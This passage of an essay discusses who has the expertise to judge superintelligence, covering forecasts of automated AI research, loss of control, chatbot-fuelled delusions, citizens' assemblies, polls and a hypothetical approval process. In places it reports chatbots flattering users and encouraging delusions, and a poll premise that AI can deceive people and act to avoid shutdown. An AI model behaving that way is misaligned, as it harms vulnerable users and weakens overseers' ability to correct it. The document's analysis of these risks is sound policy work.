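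Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz had already proposed the label "post-normal science" for questions with high stakes and great uncertainty. They thought that nobody could separate facts from values in such cases, so people outside science should help review the evidence. Superintelligence seems to fit this description closely. Collins and Evans objected that the label covers both disputes that research could settle and disputes that it could not, and that it treats different kinds of knowledge as interchangeable. Their objection is a good reason to divide the question of superintelligence into parts before asking who should answer it.

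### Dividing the question

The decision about superintelligence contains at least five questions. Collins and Evans did not classify them, but their scheme suggests the following answers.

| Question | Type | Who has contributory expertise today |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build it, and when? | Golem for "can", reflexive historical for "when" | Researchers who train the most advanced models, and specialists in chips and computing |
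| Could anyone control it? | Golem for present models, historical for a superintelligence | Researchers who test present models; nobody for a superintelligence |
| How would firms and states behave? | Reflexive historical | Specialists in arms control, competition and regulation, and people who have worked inside the firms |
| What would happen to people's lives? | Reflexive historical | Economists, sociologists, and people who know a trade from the inside |
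| Should anyone build it? | A choice, outside all four types | Nobody |

### Whether and when anyone could build it

Whether superintelligence is possible is a Golem question. A working system would settle it, but a century of failed attempts would not prove superintelligence impossible.

Much of the current dispute is about whether AI could take over the research that improves AI. Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* in September 2026. Their co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced models. Because developers can run many copies of an AI system at once, a system that could do this work might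 add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help build better successors. As evidence that the process has begun, they cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists obstacles that the paper acknowledges: limits on computing hardware, the difficulty of automating all of the work, and diminishing returns to research. The second matters because the work that isn't automated limits the overall speedup. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on work that AI can do and 20 on waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If AI does its part a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 20 days, so it is only about five times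 faster overall. Whether someone predicts an explosion or a one-off gain depends on whether they expect those 20 days to shrink as AI improves.

Measuring the 20 may not settle this. Experts at a workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, did not agree on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's January 2026 report on the workshop, warns that new data may not resolve the conflict, because each view comes with its own assumptions about how AI research works. According to the report, some of the experts see AI's growing role as a step towards full automation, and others as a "mundane extension" of existing software tools. Anthropic's 26% could fit either view. This resembles the experimenter's regress, in which scientists must decide what counts as a good experiment before they can use its result. It also makes the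 four types harder to apply, because the experts would disagree about whether they face a Golem question or a historical one. Yearley had raised a similar objection to post-normal science, that people may disagree about which questions belong to it.

In an earlier version of the dispute, in the 1990s, Collins argued from his work on tacit knowledge that much expertise belongs only to social beings, who pick it up by living among others. This is a claim about what machines can learn, so a sociologist can contribute to the technical phase. If Anthropic's figure is sound, it casts some doubt on a strong version of his claim, because people learn to do research largely from one another.

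The best-known surveys on when AGI will arrive come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs and costs no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying the figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

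Other insiders expect much faster change. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. The two forecasts can both be right, because a system might automate AI research without being cheap, on sale or good at every office job. Neither event is superintelligence. Still, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. Experts' doubts about their own answers accounted for about half the variation in the forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half.

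Predicting when superintelligence will arrive also involves predicting politics. Suppose two researchers agree that it has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 if governments leave developers alone, and a 10% chance if they impose strict limits. One thinks strict limits have a 30% chance of happening, so she should put the overall chance at 45%. The other thinks they have a 70% chance, so he should put it at 25%. A survey would record a 20-point disagreement between AI experts, even though the two agree about the technology.

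Researchers' views also differ by workplace. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews were not a representative poll of the field, because 157 other researchers declined or did not answer, and the team chose some participants because they had written about the subject and found others through personal contacts.

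Company researchers may be more confident because they see unreleased systems. But people who expect superintelligence are also more likely to take a job building it, and companies gain when investors believe it is near. The interviews cannot separate these explanations. A minister who defers to the people closest to the systems takes a side in the dispute, perhaps without realising it.

### Whether anyone could control it

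Control of present models is a Golem question. Researchers can tempt a model to break its rules, count how often it does, and let others repeat the test. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 trials. A model that breaks the rules 0.3% of the time, or about 3,000 times per million uses, would still pass that test about once in 20 attempts, so the result doesn't rule out that rate. The result also applies only to that model under those conditions. A superintelligence would be a different and far more capable system, and if losing control of it were irreversible, researchers could run the decisive experiment only once.

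Lack of direct experience does not by itself disqualify a core set. When Collins argued with Barry Barish about LIGO in 2000, no physicist had directly detected a gravitational wave, and none would until 2015. But physicists had a theory that predicted what the signal would look like, and Barish could calculate what he would gain by making a detector's arms a hundred times longer than the 40-metre prototype's. AI researchers can often predict how much better a larger model will do at the task they train it on, but they have no comparable theory of what else it will be able to do, or of what it will do when nobody is checking. They have contributory expertise, but only in existing systems, which are comparable to the 40-metre prototype.

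An ordinary core set also contains rivals who can examine one another's work. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If they are right, outsiders will be unable to repeat the most important tests, and the core set will shrink to people whose employers profit from the results. Testers are also starting to depend on the kind of system they are testing. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) reports that Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta and a co-author of the September paper, told the *Wall Street Journal* that people now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents.

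Specialists disagree more about control than about almost anything else in the field. The first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts led by Bengio produced in January 2025, recorded that some experts thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. The strongest warnings have since become more urgent. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind deserves more attention than a warning from someone who has always been alarmed, but it is one person's judgement. Yann LeCun, who blames this year's incidents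 mainly on engineering mistakes, took no part in writing the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă*.

Wynne's classification of uncertainty, which Collins and Evans summarise, helps explain why percentages can mislead in forecasts about superintelligence. He speaks of risk when people know the odds, uncertainty when they know what matters but not the odds, ignorance when they do not know what matters, and indeterminacy when the result depends on how others will use a system. He complains that regulators tend to treat the other three as risk. A casino can calculate a 60% chance by counting the ways a game can end. A researcher who gives a 60% chance of losing control of a superintelligence may be sincerely summarising her opinion, but the number does not show the large amount of ignorance behind it.

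### How firms and states would behave

Competition between companies and countries is a clear case of indeterminacy, and forecasts can alter it. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of one side gaining a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. A government that believes such a forecast may therefore act in ways it would not otherwise have considered, whether or not the technology would have delivered the lead.

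Field and colleagues asked participants whether companies would release a system that could speed up AI research or keep it to themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep it, four expected a public release, and six thought it would vary or gave a more complicated answer. One researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, which would make selling access a poor use of scarce chips. A startup founder thought researchers overestimate how secretive companies would be, because the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. A scientist at a leading AI company said the government would step in and "the FBI would raid them".

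These answers draw on different kinds of knowledge. The researcher is well placed to compare the costs of chips and staff, and the founder presumably knows something about investors. But working on AI models doesn't give anyone special insight into the FBI. People who have negotiated arms treaties, investigated monopolies or managed a crisis between governments would have more to offer on that point, even if they can't explain how a model learns.

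### What would happen to people's lives

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. The gap was wider for problem-solving, with 72.7% of experts and 48.6% of the public expecting AI to make people better at it. About two-thirds of both groups expected people to become worse at forming personal relationships.

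The difference does not show that the public is misinformed, because answering "positive" means judging the outcome as well as predicting it. Suppose AI halves the price of translation and half the country's translators lose their jobs. A publisher and a translator could agree on both facts and give the survey opposite answers.

Economists have contributory expertise on wages and employment, and some have worked with forecasters, as in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Users also have relevant knowledge. Collins and Evans put cars, bicycles and computers in a separate class of technologies, whose users help determine what counts as a good design, and note that companies consult their most skilled customers as experts. A court interpreter who has corrected machine translations for two years knows which mistakes slip past a lawyer. Her experience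 is good evidence about present systems and her own trade, but not about what work would remain if machines did nearly all intellectual work better than people. Economists have no past example of that either, so their advantage over her is smaller on this question than on next year's unemployment rate.

### Whether to build it

Answers to the other four questions would inform the decision whether to build a superintelligence but could not settle it, because no experiment can show how much risk is worth taking. Moral philosophers can help by exposing inconsistencies or by working out what a principle implies for future generations. One of them, Hilary Greaves, co-wrote the September paper. Her training gives her skill in argument but does not entitle her to a larger say in the decision.

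Collins and Evans thought that while the facts are in dispute, the political and technical processes should run in parallel, with the political one taking priority at first. On this view, a government would be wrong to wait for experts to agree about controlling superintelligence before asking the public about the risk.

### If nobody is an expert

Some people conclude from experts' disagreement about superintelligence that everyone's opinion on it is equally good. Collins and Evans described in 2002 how people reach this kind of conclusion. When a science becomes public before its specialists agree, outsiders see the specialists quarrel, change their minds and rely on everyday reasoning, so scientists no longer seem different from everyone else.

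Nobody has contributory expertise in superintelligence itself. If nobody knows the answer, no opinion has authority, and adding up opinions will not create any. If 10,000 people guess how many coins are in a sealed box they have never seen or lifted, the average will reflect how people imagine boxes. Someone who has packed similar boxes should do better, even if this one is larger than any of hers. The people who train and test current models are in her position. Their knowledge may be a poor guide to a superintelligence, but it bears on the question more directly than general knowledge does.

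The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, gives a small check on this. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median member of the public predicted that this would rise to 3 hours by the end of the year, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's forecast and made the experts' look too low.

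The median expert expected the figure to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 2037. Even if it doubled only once a year from May 2026, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. Both groups have probably underestimated the pace, but the public by much more. This is a single benchmark, and it doesn't measure control or livelihoods.

The survey's superforecasters, who qualify by having predicted accurately in earlier tournaments, answered 3.5 hours and 2028. They need no credentials in AI, so a layperson can forecast the field as well as the experts do, and on this evidence slightly better. That is a reason to look for people with proven forecasting skill rather than treat everyone's forecast alike.

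People have an equal claim to take part in deciding whether to build superintelligence because they would have to live with the result. That claim would be just as strong even if there were experts who knew the exact probability of disaster.

### How far an engineer's authority reaches

Besides technical safeguards, Chan and colleagues propose embedding auditors in AI companies, setting a speed limit on growth in capabilities, clarifying how deterrence would work during an intelligence explosion, and preparing for disruption in the labour market. These proposals need different kinds of experts. Computer scientists can say what it would take to keep AI research on a network with no outside connection, but advice on deterrence needs people who have studied how nuclear powers behave in a crisis.

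The paper seems to take account of this, since the economist Anton Korinek and the legal scholar Christoph Winter signed it, as did Greaves. The industry scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom. But news coverage led with Hinton, Bengio and the company scientists, so a reader could easily take every recommendation as coming from people who know how AI works. On Collins and Evans's account, Hinton has the standing of a well-read layperson when he discusses unemployment, unless he has done the work to acquire more.

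Credentials are a poor guide to the technical part too. Clark was a technology journalist before he helped found Anthropic. He is a layperson about machine learning on the strict definition, although he has spent years among its practitioners and evidently has interactional expertise. He says he based his 60% estimate on public information, so others can check his reasoning without deciding whether he is an expert.

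AI researchers do have relevant experience with one social question, how their own employers behave. They may know whether managers shortened a safety test to meet a launch date, which no political scientist can learn from published sources. This makes them valuable witnesses about their companies, but not about what China or Congress would do.

Interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge leaves many policy questions unsettled. Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a similar path, in which AI first gets better at coding and then gradually takes over research. Nearly all wanted more transparency from the companies, but they were split on whether governments should set red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response if a developer crossed them. Some thought certain safeguards could be worse than the danger. Judging that requires knowing how governments enforce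 rules and how companies get around them, and training models teaches little about either.

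## Forms of lay contribution that fit the question

Someone who has never trained an AI model can report how AI has affected her, study the field until she can argue with specialists, sit on a panel drawn by lottery, or vote. People have tried all four, mostly on much smaller questions than superintelligence.

### Reports from experience

In early 2025 the uncle of Etienne Brisson, a young man from Quebec, was in hospital after a breakdown that involved a chatbot. Brisson found no proper research on such cases, so he began collecting them from Reddit, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. That March he started the Human Line Project, a nonprofit with a support group for people who have had delusions while using chatbots, though Futurism's *Reality Check* dates the project to the summer. It had collected more than 50 accounts through an online form when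 Futurism wrote about it, and Michigan Public (2026) put its membership at around 200 by January 2026.

In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It later said the estimate was uncertain and might change significantly, according to the Pulitzer Center. So users and families raised the problem in public before OpenAI published a measurement of it, whichever founding date is right, though that does not show when the company first looked into it privately. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had already suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, so the idea did not start with users, but two years later they had actual cases.

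OpenAI's figure amounts to 7 users in every 10,000. Some people in any group of 800 million will be psychotic or manic in a given week. If the usual rate among similar people were also 7 in 10,000, the chatbot might have added nothing. If it were 5, the chatbot might account for 160,000 people. Members of a support group cannot tell which is true, for the same reason that parents could not tell whether MMR caused autism. Only OpenAI could start counting, because no one else had the conversations of all 800 million users.

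Chatbot users have one kind of evidence that the parents lacked, a transcript. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief and telling her she was not crazy. But she had also been short of sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, and Pierre and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent such cases are new psychoses or existing ones made worse. The researcher Chancellor, quoted in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, thinks AI can start the downward spiral without creating the biological conditions for it.

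A government can learn most from these reports about how firms behave. A company released a product to hundreds of millions of people, and a volunteer with an online form was among the first to document a serious harm. The reports also have some bearing on whether people can control AI systems. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to be agreed with. Researchers who worry about superintelligence fear a much more capable system that has learned to win its judges' approval instead of doing what they want. The support group's cases show that a mild version of this fault can survive testing and reach the public, but not how often a superintelligence would have it or whether anyone would notice.

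Learning from users also requires that some of them recover. The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) describes a man it calls Mr Thomas, who broke free of his chatbot after a night of sleeping rough, joined the group, and recognised new members doing what he had done six months before. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence were irreversible, nobody would be left to compare experiences in this way.

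Workers' experience is relevant to how AI would affect people's lives. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. He presumably knows better than an economist which parts of his job would be hardest to automate. He has no special knowledge of when automation will happen, and he did not claim any.

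### Self-taught spokespeople

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not attend high school or university. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he did much to start the study of how to keep advanced AI under human control. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to advanced AI development. He is a layperson on a strict definition because he has no formal qualification in the field, but he helped create it. His critics object that he formed his main arguments before anyone had trained a large language model. It is fair to ask whether his expertise is current, but a degree would not settle that.

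Few campaigners can repeat his route, because they would now have a large field to catch up with. Their most useful work may be to notice choices that specialists have taken for granted, and to turn other people's complaints into questions that researchers can investigate. Brisson has partly done the latter through his nonprofit, which conducts research and works with lawyers who are suing AI companies.

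AI companies can train a model without campaigners' cooperation, so campaigners lack the leverage that AIDS patients had over researchers who needed them for trials. Harrington could also read the published results of the trials he criticised, whereas much of the relevant evidence on AI concerns systems that companies have not released. Lawsuits may give campaigners some leverage, since a court can order a company to produce documents. Seven families sued OpenAI in November 2025.

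Harrington had to compile his own glossary. A chatbot can explain the same paper ten times, which should make it much easier to learn a field, but the experiments so far are discouraging. In seven studies with more than 10,000 participants, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) compared people who learned about a topic from a model's summary with people who followed ordinary web links. The summary readers reported shallower knowledge and then wrote sparser, less original advice, even when the underlying facts were the same. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. The participants scored about three points above the usual level but overestimated their scores by about four.

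Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) tested whether access to a language model helps people with medical decisions. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of symptoms and asked what might be wrong. On their own, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Some left out symptoms, and others missed the right answer when the model gave it. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for what the user has left out.

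All of these experiments gave people a short task, so they are weak evidence about someone who studies with a model for two years. None of them tested whether a participant could hold a conversation with specialists, which interactional expertise requires. Still, people misjudged how much they had learned, which is a bad sign for anyone preparing to face an expert committee alone.

Allan Brooks, who helped found the Human Line group, is an extreme example of someone misled by a chatbot. A corporate recruiter near Toronto with no training in mathematics, he spent about three weeks in 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new mathematical theory. He asked it dozens of times whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. Harrington's first talk to AIDS researchers was full of errors, but the researchers recognized them and had no wish to please him, and a campaigner who learns from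 a chatbot still needs an audience like that.

### Panels drawn by lottery

Organisers of a citizens' panel write to a random sample of residents, then hold a second lottery among those who agree to take part (*From Clicks to Consensus*, 2026). They usually balance the draw so that the panel resembles the population in age, sex and similar traits. Members hear from experts, question them, argue with one another, and vote on recommendations. Because members have ordinary interests and enough time to think, they are best suited to the question of whether to build superintelligence and on what terms.

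Panels on AI are recent. In November 2023, when the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the group Connected by Data convened eleven members of the public as a People's Panel on AI. They followed the public events around the summit but did not attend the summit itself. Their seven recommendations included a global governing body for AI with citizens among its members. In early 2024 the Belgian government, which then held the EU Council presidency, brought 60 residents together for three weekends to write a citizens' vision of AI for European leaders.

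The most unusual experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, trained a model on a constitution drawn from a public vote. A constitution here is a list of principles that a company trains a model to follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote online on possible principles and to add their own. The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the resulting model was less biased in some areas than the one trained on the company's list. The organisers wrote the opening statements, decided how to merge the results into principles, and were free to ignore the result. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from the model and a handful of outsiders.

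Later panels have mostly produced longer lists of recommendations. In Ireland, 24 people made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare (The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 people wrote 20 proposals, alongside a survey of 734 residents (EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*). In November 2026, about 150 people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, with AI among the topics (The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*).

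The organisers all had a stake in the subject. The Irish one was a platform that connects patient groups with scientists and industry, the Swiss one was a technical university's AI centre, and the Commission writes the laws its panel was advising on. A stake makes the choice of question and witnesses worth examining, though it does not prove bias. The best-documented case is in the United States.

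#### Snohomish County

In 2025 reporters in Washington State used public records to show that city staff had been writing emails, speeches and even policy with ChatGPT. Snohomish County's council then backed a civic assembly on how the county government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) followed the assembly's 29 members, who met for three weekends in spring 2026 and received $500 each. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number as 40. The voting supports KNKX's figure. One proposal failed with 79% of the vote, which matches 23 votes out of 29, but no whole number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79%.

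Thirty-five recommendations received the 80% support needed to pass. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents, and an oversight board that includes technical experts and members of the public. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for its employees and not to replace whole departments fell one vote short.

The members were less happy with the terms they had been given. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, said that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental cost of data centres. The director of the nonprofit that ran the assembly explained that they had to concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own list of environmental proposals, which the facilitators eventually agreed to print as an appendix. Another member, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to stop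 the county's use of AI altogether, but realized that this was "completely not an option".

The speakers included professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but nobody who worked for the county. A county spokeswoman said officials had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, but this left the panel ignorant of the work it was trying to regulate. Several members wondered why they could not question the people for whom they were writing policy.

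A panel on superintelligence could face the same problems on a larger scale. If its organisers asked how companies should develop superintelligence safely, a member who thought nobody should develop it would be in Moralez's position. If they excluded company staff to keep the panel independent, it would lose the people who know what unreleased systems can do, but if they let the companies choose the speakers, it would hear mostly from people whose employers want permission to develop it.

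A small panel is also a poor way to measure public opinion. In a county where 30% of residents oppose a proposal, a random draw of 29 residents would usually include 4 to 13 opponents. People who care about AI are more likely to accept the invitation, and balancing the panel by age and sex does not correct for that.

#### Effects on policy

Governments have so far mainly promised to listen. The Snohomish County Council formally recognised the assembly's work in July 2026 (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), and council members have said they will consider turning the recommendations into law. The European Commission says its panel's proposals will inform its work.

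Panels have had more effect when a public vote followed. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) gives two examples. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum by about two to one. Oregon has repeatedly had a small panel study an upcoming ballot measure, hear advocates and experts, and write a statement explaining it to voters. In both cases, voters made the decision after a small group had studied the question.

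Several proposals would give panels a larger role in AI. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would select three constitutions, and the federal government would buy only models that follow one of them. Experts from government and industry would compile the material for the council's three months of training, so the regulated companies would help write the lessons. The council would choose how a model should behave but would not consider whether anyone should build it.

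Landemore proposes to start with a worldwide consultation through the chatbots themselves, because ChatGPT alone has 900 million weekly users and no government can reach that many people. She admits that its users are not a fair sample of humanity, that the models' values are often more extreme than the public's, and that the companies would control the process. The consultation would produce a first draft, which people would correct in later rounds of discussion. Her plan is realistic about the shortage of time, but the first draft would probably shape what people argued about in the later rounds, and the companies would have conducted the interviews and summarised the answers.

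In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, give citizens a job that has little to do with knowledge (2026). They think companies and governments would each accept a slowdown if they could trust their rivals to keep to it. Independent inspectors can check compliance, but inspectors hired by the companies and using the companies' own definitions of risk will not convince a rival government. A citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world and independent of both companies and governments could be a more credible witness. Its members would not need to understand neural networks, but Beijing and Washington would both have to believe that nobody had chosen the members or their advisers to suit the other side.

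### Polls and votes

Pollsters have asked about superintelligence in several ways, and the answers depend heavily on what else was on offer.

| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How "superhuman AI" should be developed | 64% never, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
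| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for a ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for standards |
| Public First, for *Politico*, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pause AI development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
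| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | A bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the text its respondents read, which described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents also read that many AI researchers thought such systems might arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, and that proponents promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Of those surveyed, 30% wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it once it was safe. The campaign counts both groups, 64% in total, on its side, but fewer than half of them want a permanent ban.

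Hardin quotes Tegmark as claiming, from the same poll, that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark got this figure by subtracting from 100% the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. The other 95% includes about 11% who were content with ordinary commercial development, and others who were unsure.

Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on 16 questions about what current AI can do. Among the highest scorers, 79% thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. The greater worry among better-informed people is weaker evidence against the deficit model than it appears, because the correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who believed those things was more likely both to score well and to be alarmed. People who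 described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%.

In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. That drop is ten times the stated margin of error of 4.2 points. The three options can still be ranked, with mandatory standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. A politician who offered voters only a ban or no regulation would therefore win support for a ban from many people who would have preferred standards.

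That ordering depends on a fact the voters could not check. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) mentions a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Specialists dispute whether anyone could build one for a superintelligence. If nobody can, "safety standards" is not an option, and the voters' choice is between a ban and an unregulated risk. In that case the poll favours a ban. A government can't learn from a poll which of these situations it is in.

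Data for Progress asked about a temporary pause and a permanent prohibition in one question. Respondents could not support the pause while opposing the prohibition, so the 68% support reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* does not show how many wanted each. But the bill was supported by 72% of Democrats, 63% of Republicans and 70% of independents.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Public First's wording produced a smaller lead for the cautious side, perhaps because it offered a plain choice and recorded the undecided. InfoCom reports that between 45% and 51% of respondents wanted a pause in each of six countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause, but nearly half also thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking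 risks.

Pollsters with no campaign to support have found similar unease about AI in general. In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. The Future of Life Institute's poll therefore probably did not create the caution it measured, although its wording may have increased it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another poll, published days before the midterm elections, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

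A majority can establish that people have not agreed to a risk, which is the main thing a government needs to know before letting a company impose it on them, but it cannot establish how large the risk is. Public First found that 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and the chance of that would be the same if the figure were 2% or 70%. A national majority also cannot consent for people in other countries, who would face the same danger.

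### An illustration: whether to lift a prohibition

As an illustration, suppose a country has banned the development of superintelligence and a company asks it to lift the ban for one project. The process below for deciding the request, which no government has adopted, combines all four kinds of contribution and makes different people responsible for the facts, the terms and the choice.

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
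|---|---|---|
| Setting the terms | A terms panel of 100 residents, drawn by lottery | Before seeing the company's evidence, they decide which harms count, how much risk is acceptable and which options voters must have, including keeping the ban |
| Collecting reports | Anyone, including users, workers and campaigners | They submit evidence to an independent office, which must publish a reply to every substantial point |
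| Judging the facts | Specialists on each part of the question | They answer the terms panel's factual questions, publish their disagreements, and list every assumption that is a choice |
| Checking the work | Rival researchers and self-taught spokespeople who can follow it | They examine the data and look for choices that the specialists have missed |
| Public hearing | A new panel of 100, also drawn by lottery | They question the specialists, call some witnesses of their own and write a short statement for voters |
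| Voting | The whole electorate | They rank the options |
| Acting and reviewing | Parliament | It decides, publishes its reasons if it departs from the advice or the vote, and restores the ban if the company breaks the conditions |

The terms panel acts early because there may be no time to consult anyone in an emergency. Xiyue argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) that an assembly that has met in advance can give officials limits to work within. Acting early also matters when a company makes a request, because a panel that has already seen an impressive demonstration may set its limit to suit what it saw.

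Suppose the terms panel will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently losing control of the system. It will send the request to voters only if at least 16 of 20 specialists put the chance below that limit. Eight do so, seven put it at 1 in 100 or higher, and five refuse to give a number because no test could support one. The ban therefore stays without a vote. The specialists publish what evidence would change their minds, so the company knows what it would have to show next time. The public has left the safety judgment to the specialists, who have not had to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is acceptable.

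Suppose that some years later 17 of the 20 put the chance below the limit, and the terms panel has required 60% support for any change. Voters rank three options: 38% most want to keep the ban, 36% to lift it for this project under strict conditions, and 26% to abolish it. If everyone in the last group ranks the conditional option second, it beats keeping the ban by 62% to 38%, and the project goes ahead under those conditions. Counting only first choices would have kept the ban. A yes-or-no vote on abolishing the ban might also have kept it, without showing that most people would accept a limited exception.

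Collins and Evans would object most to the public hearing. Collins's experiments persuaded him that outsiders are very easy to fool, and a panel that can call its own witnesses might give a crank as much time as a leading researcher. They would probably want the sociologists they call Owls to tell the panel how many specialists agree with each witness. They would also ask whether the self-taught spokespeople had interactional expertise, and how anyone had checked. They should mostly accept the terms panel and the vote, because their theory leaves both framing and the final choice to politics.

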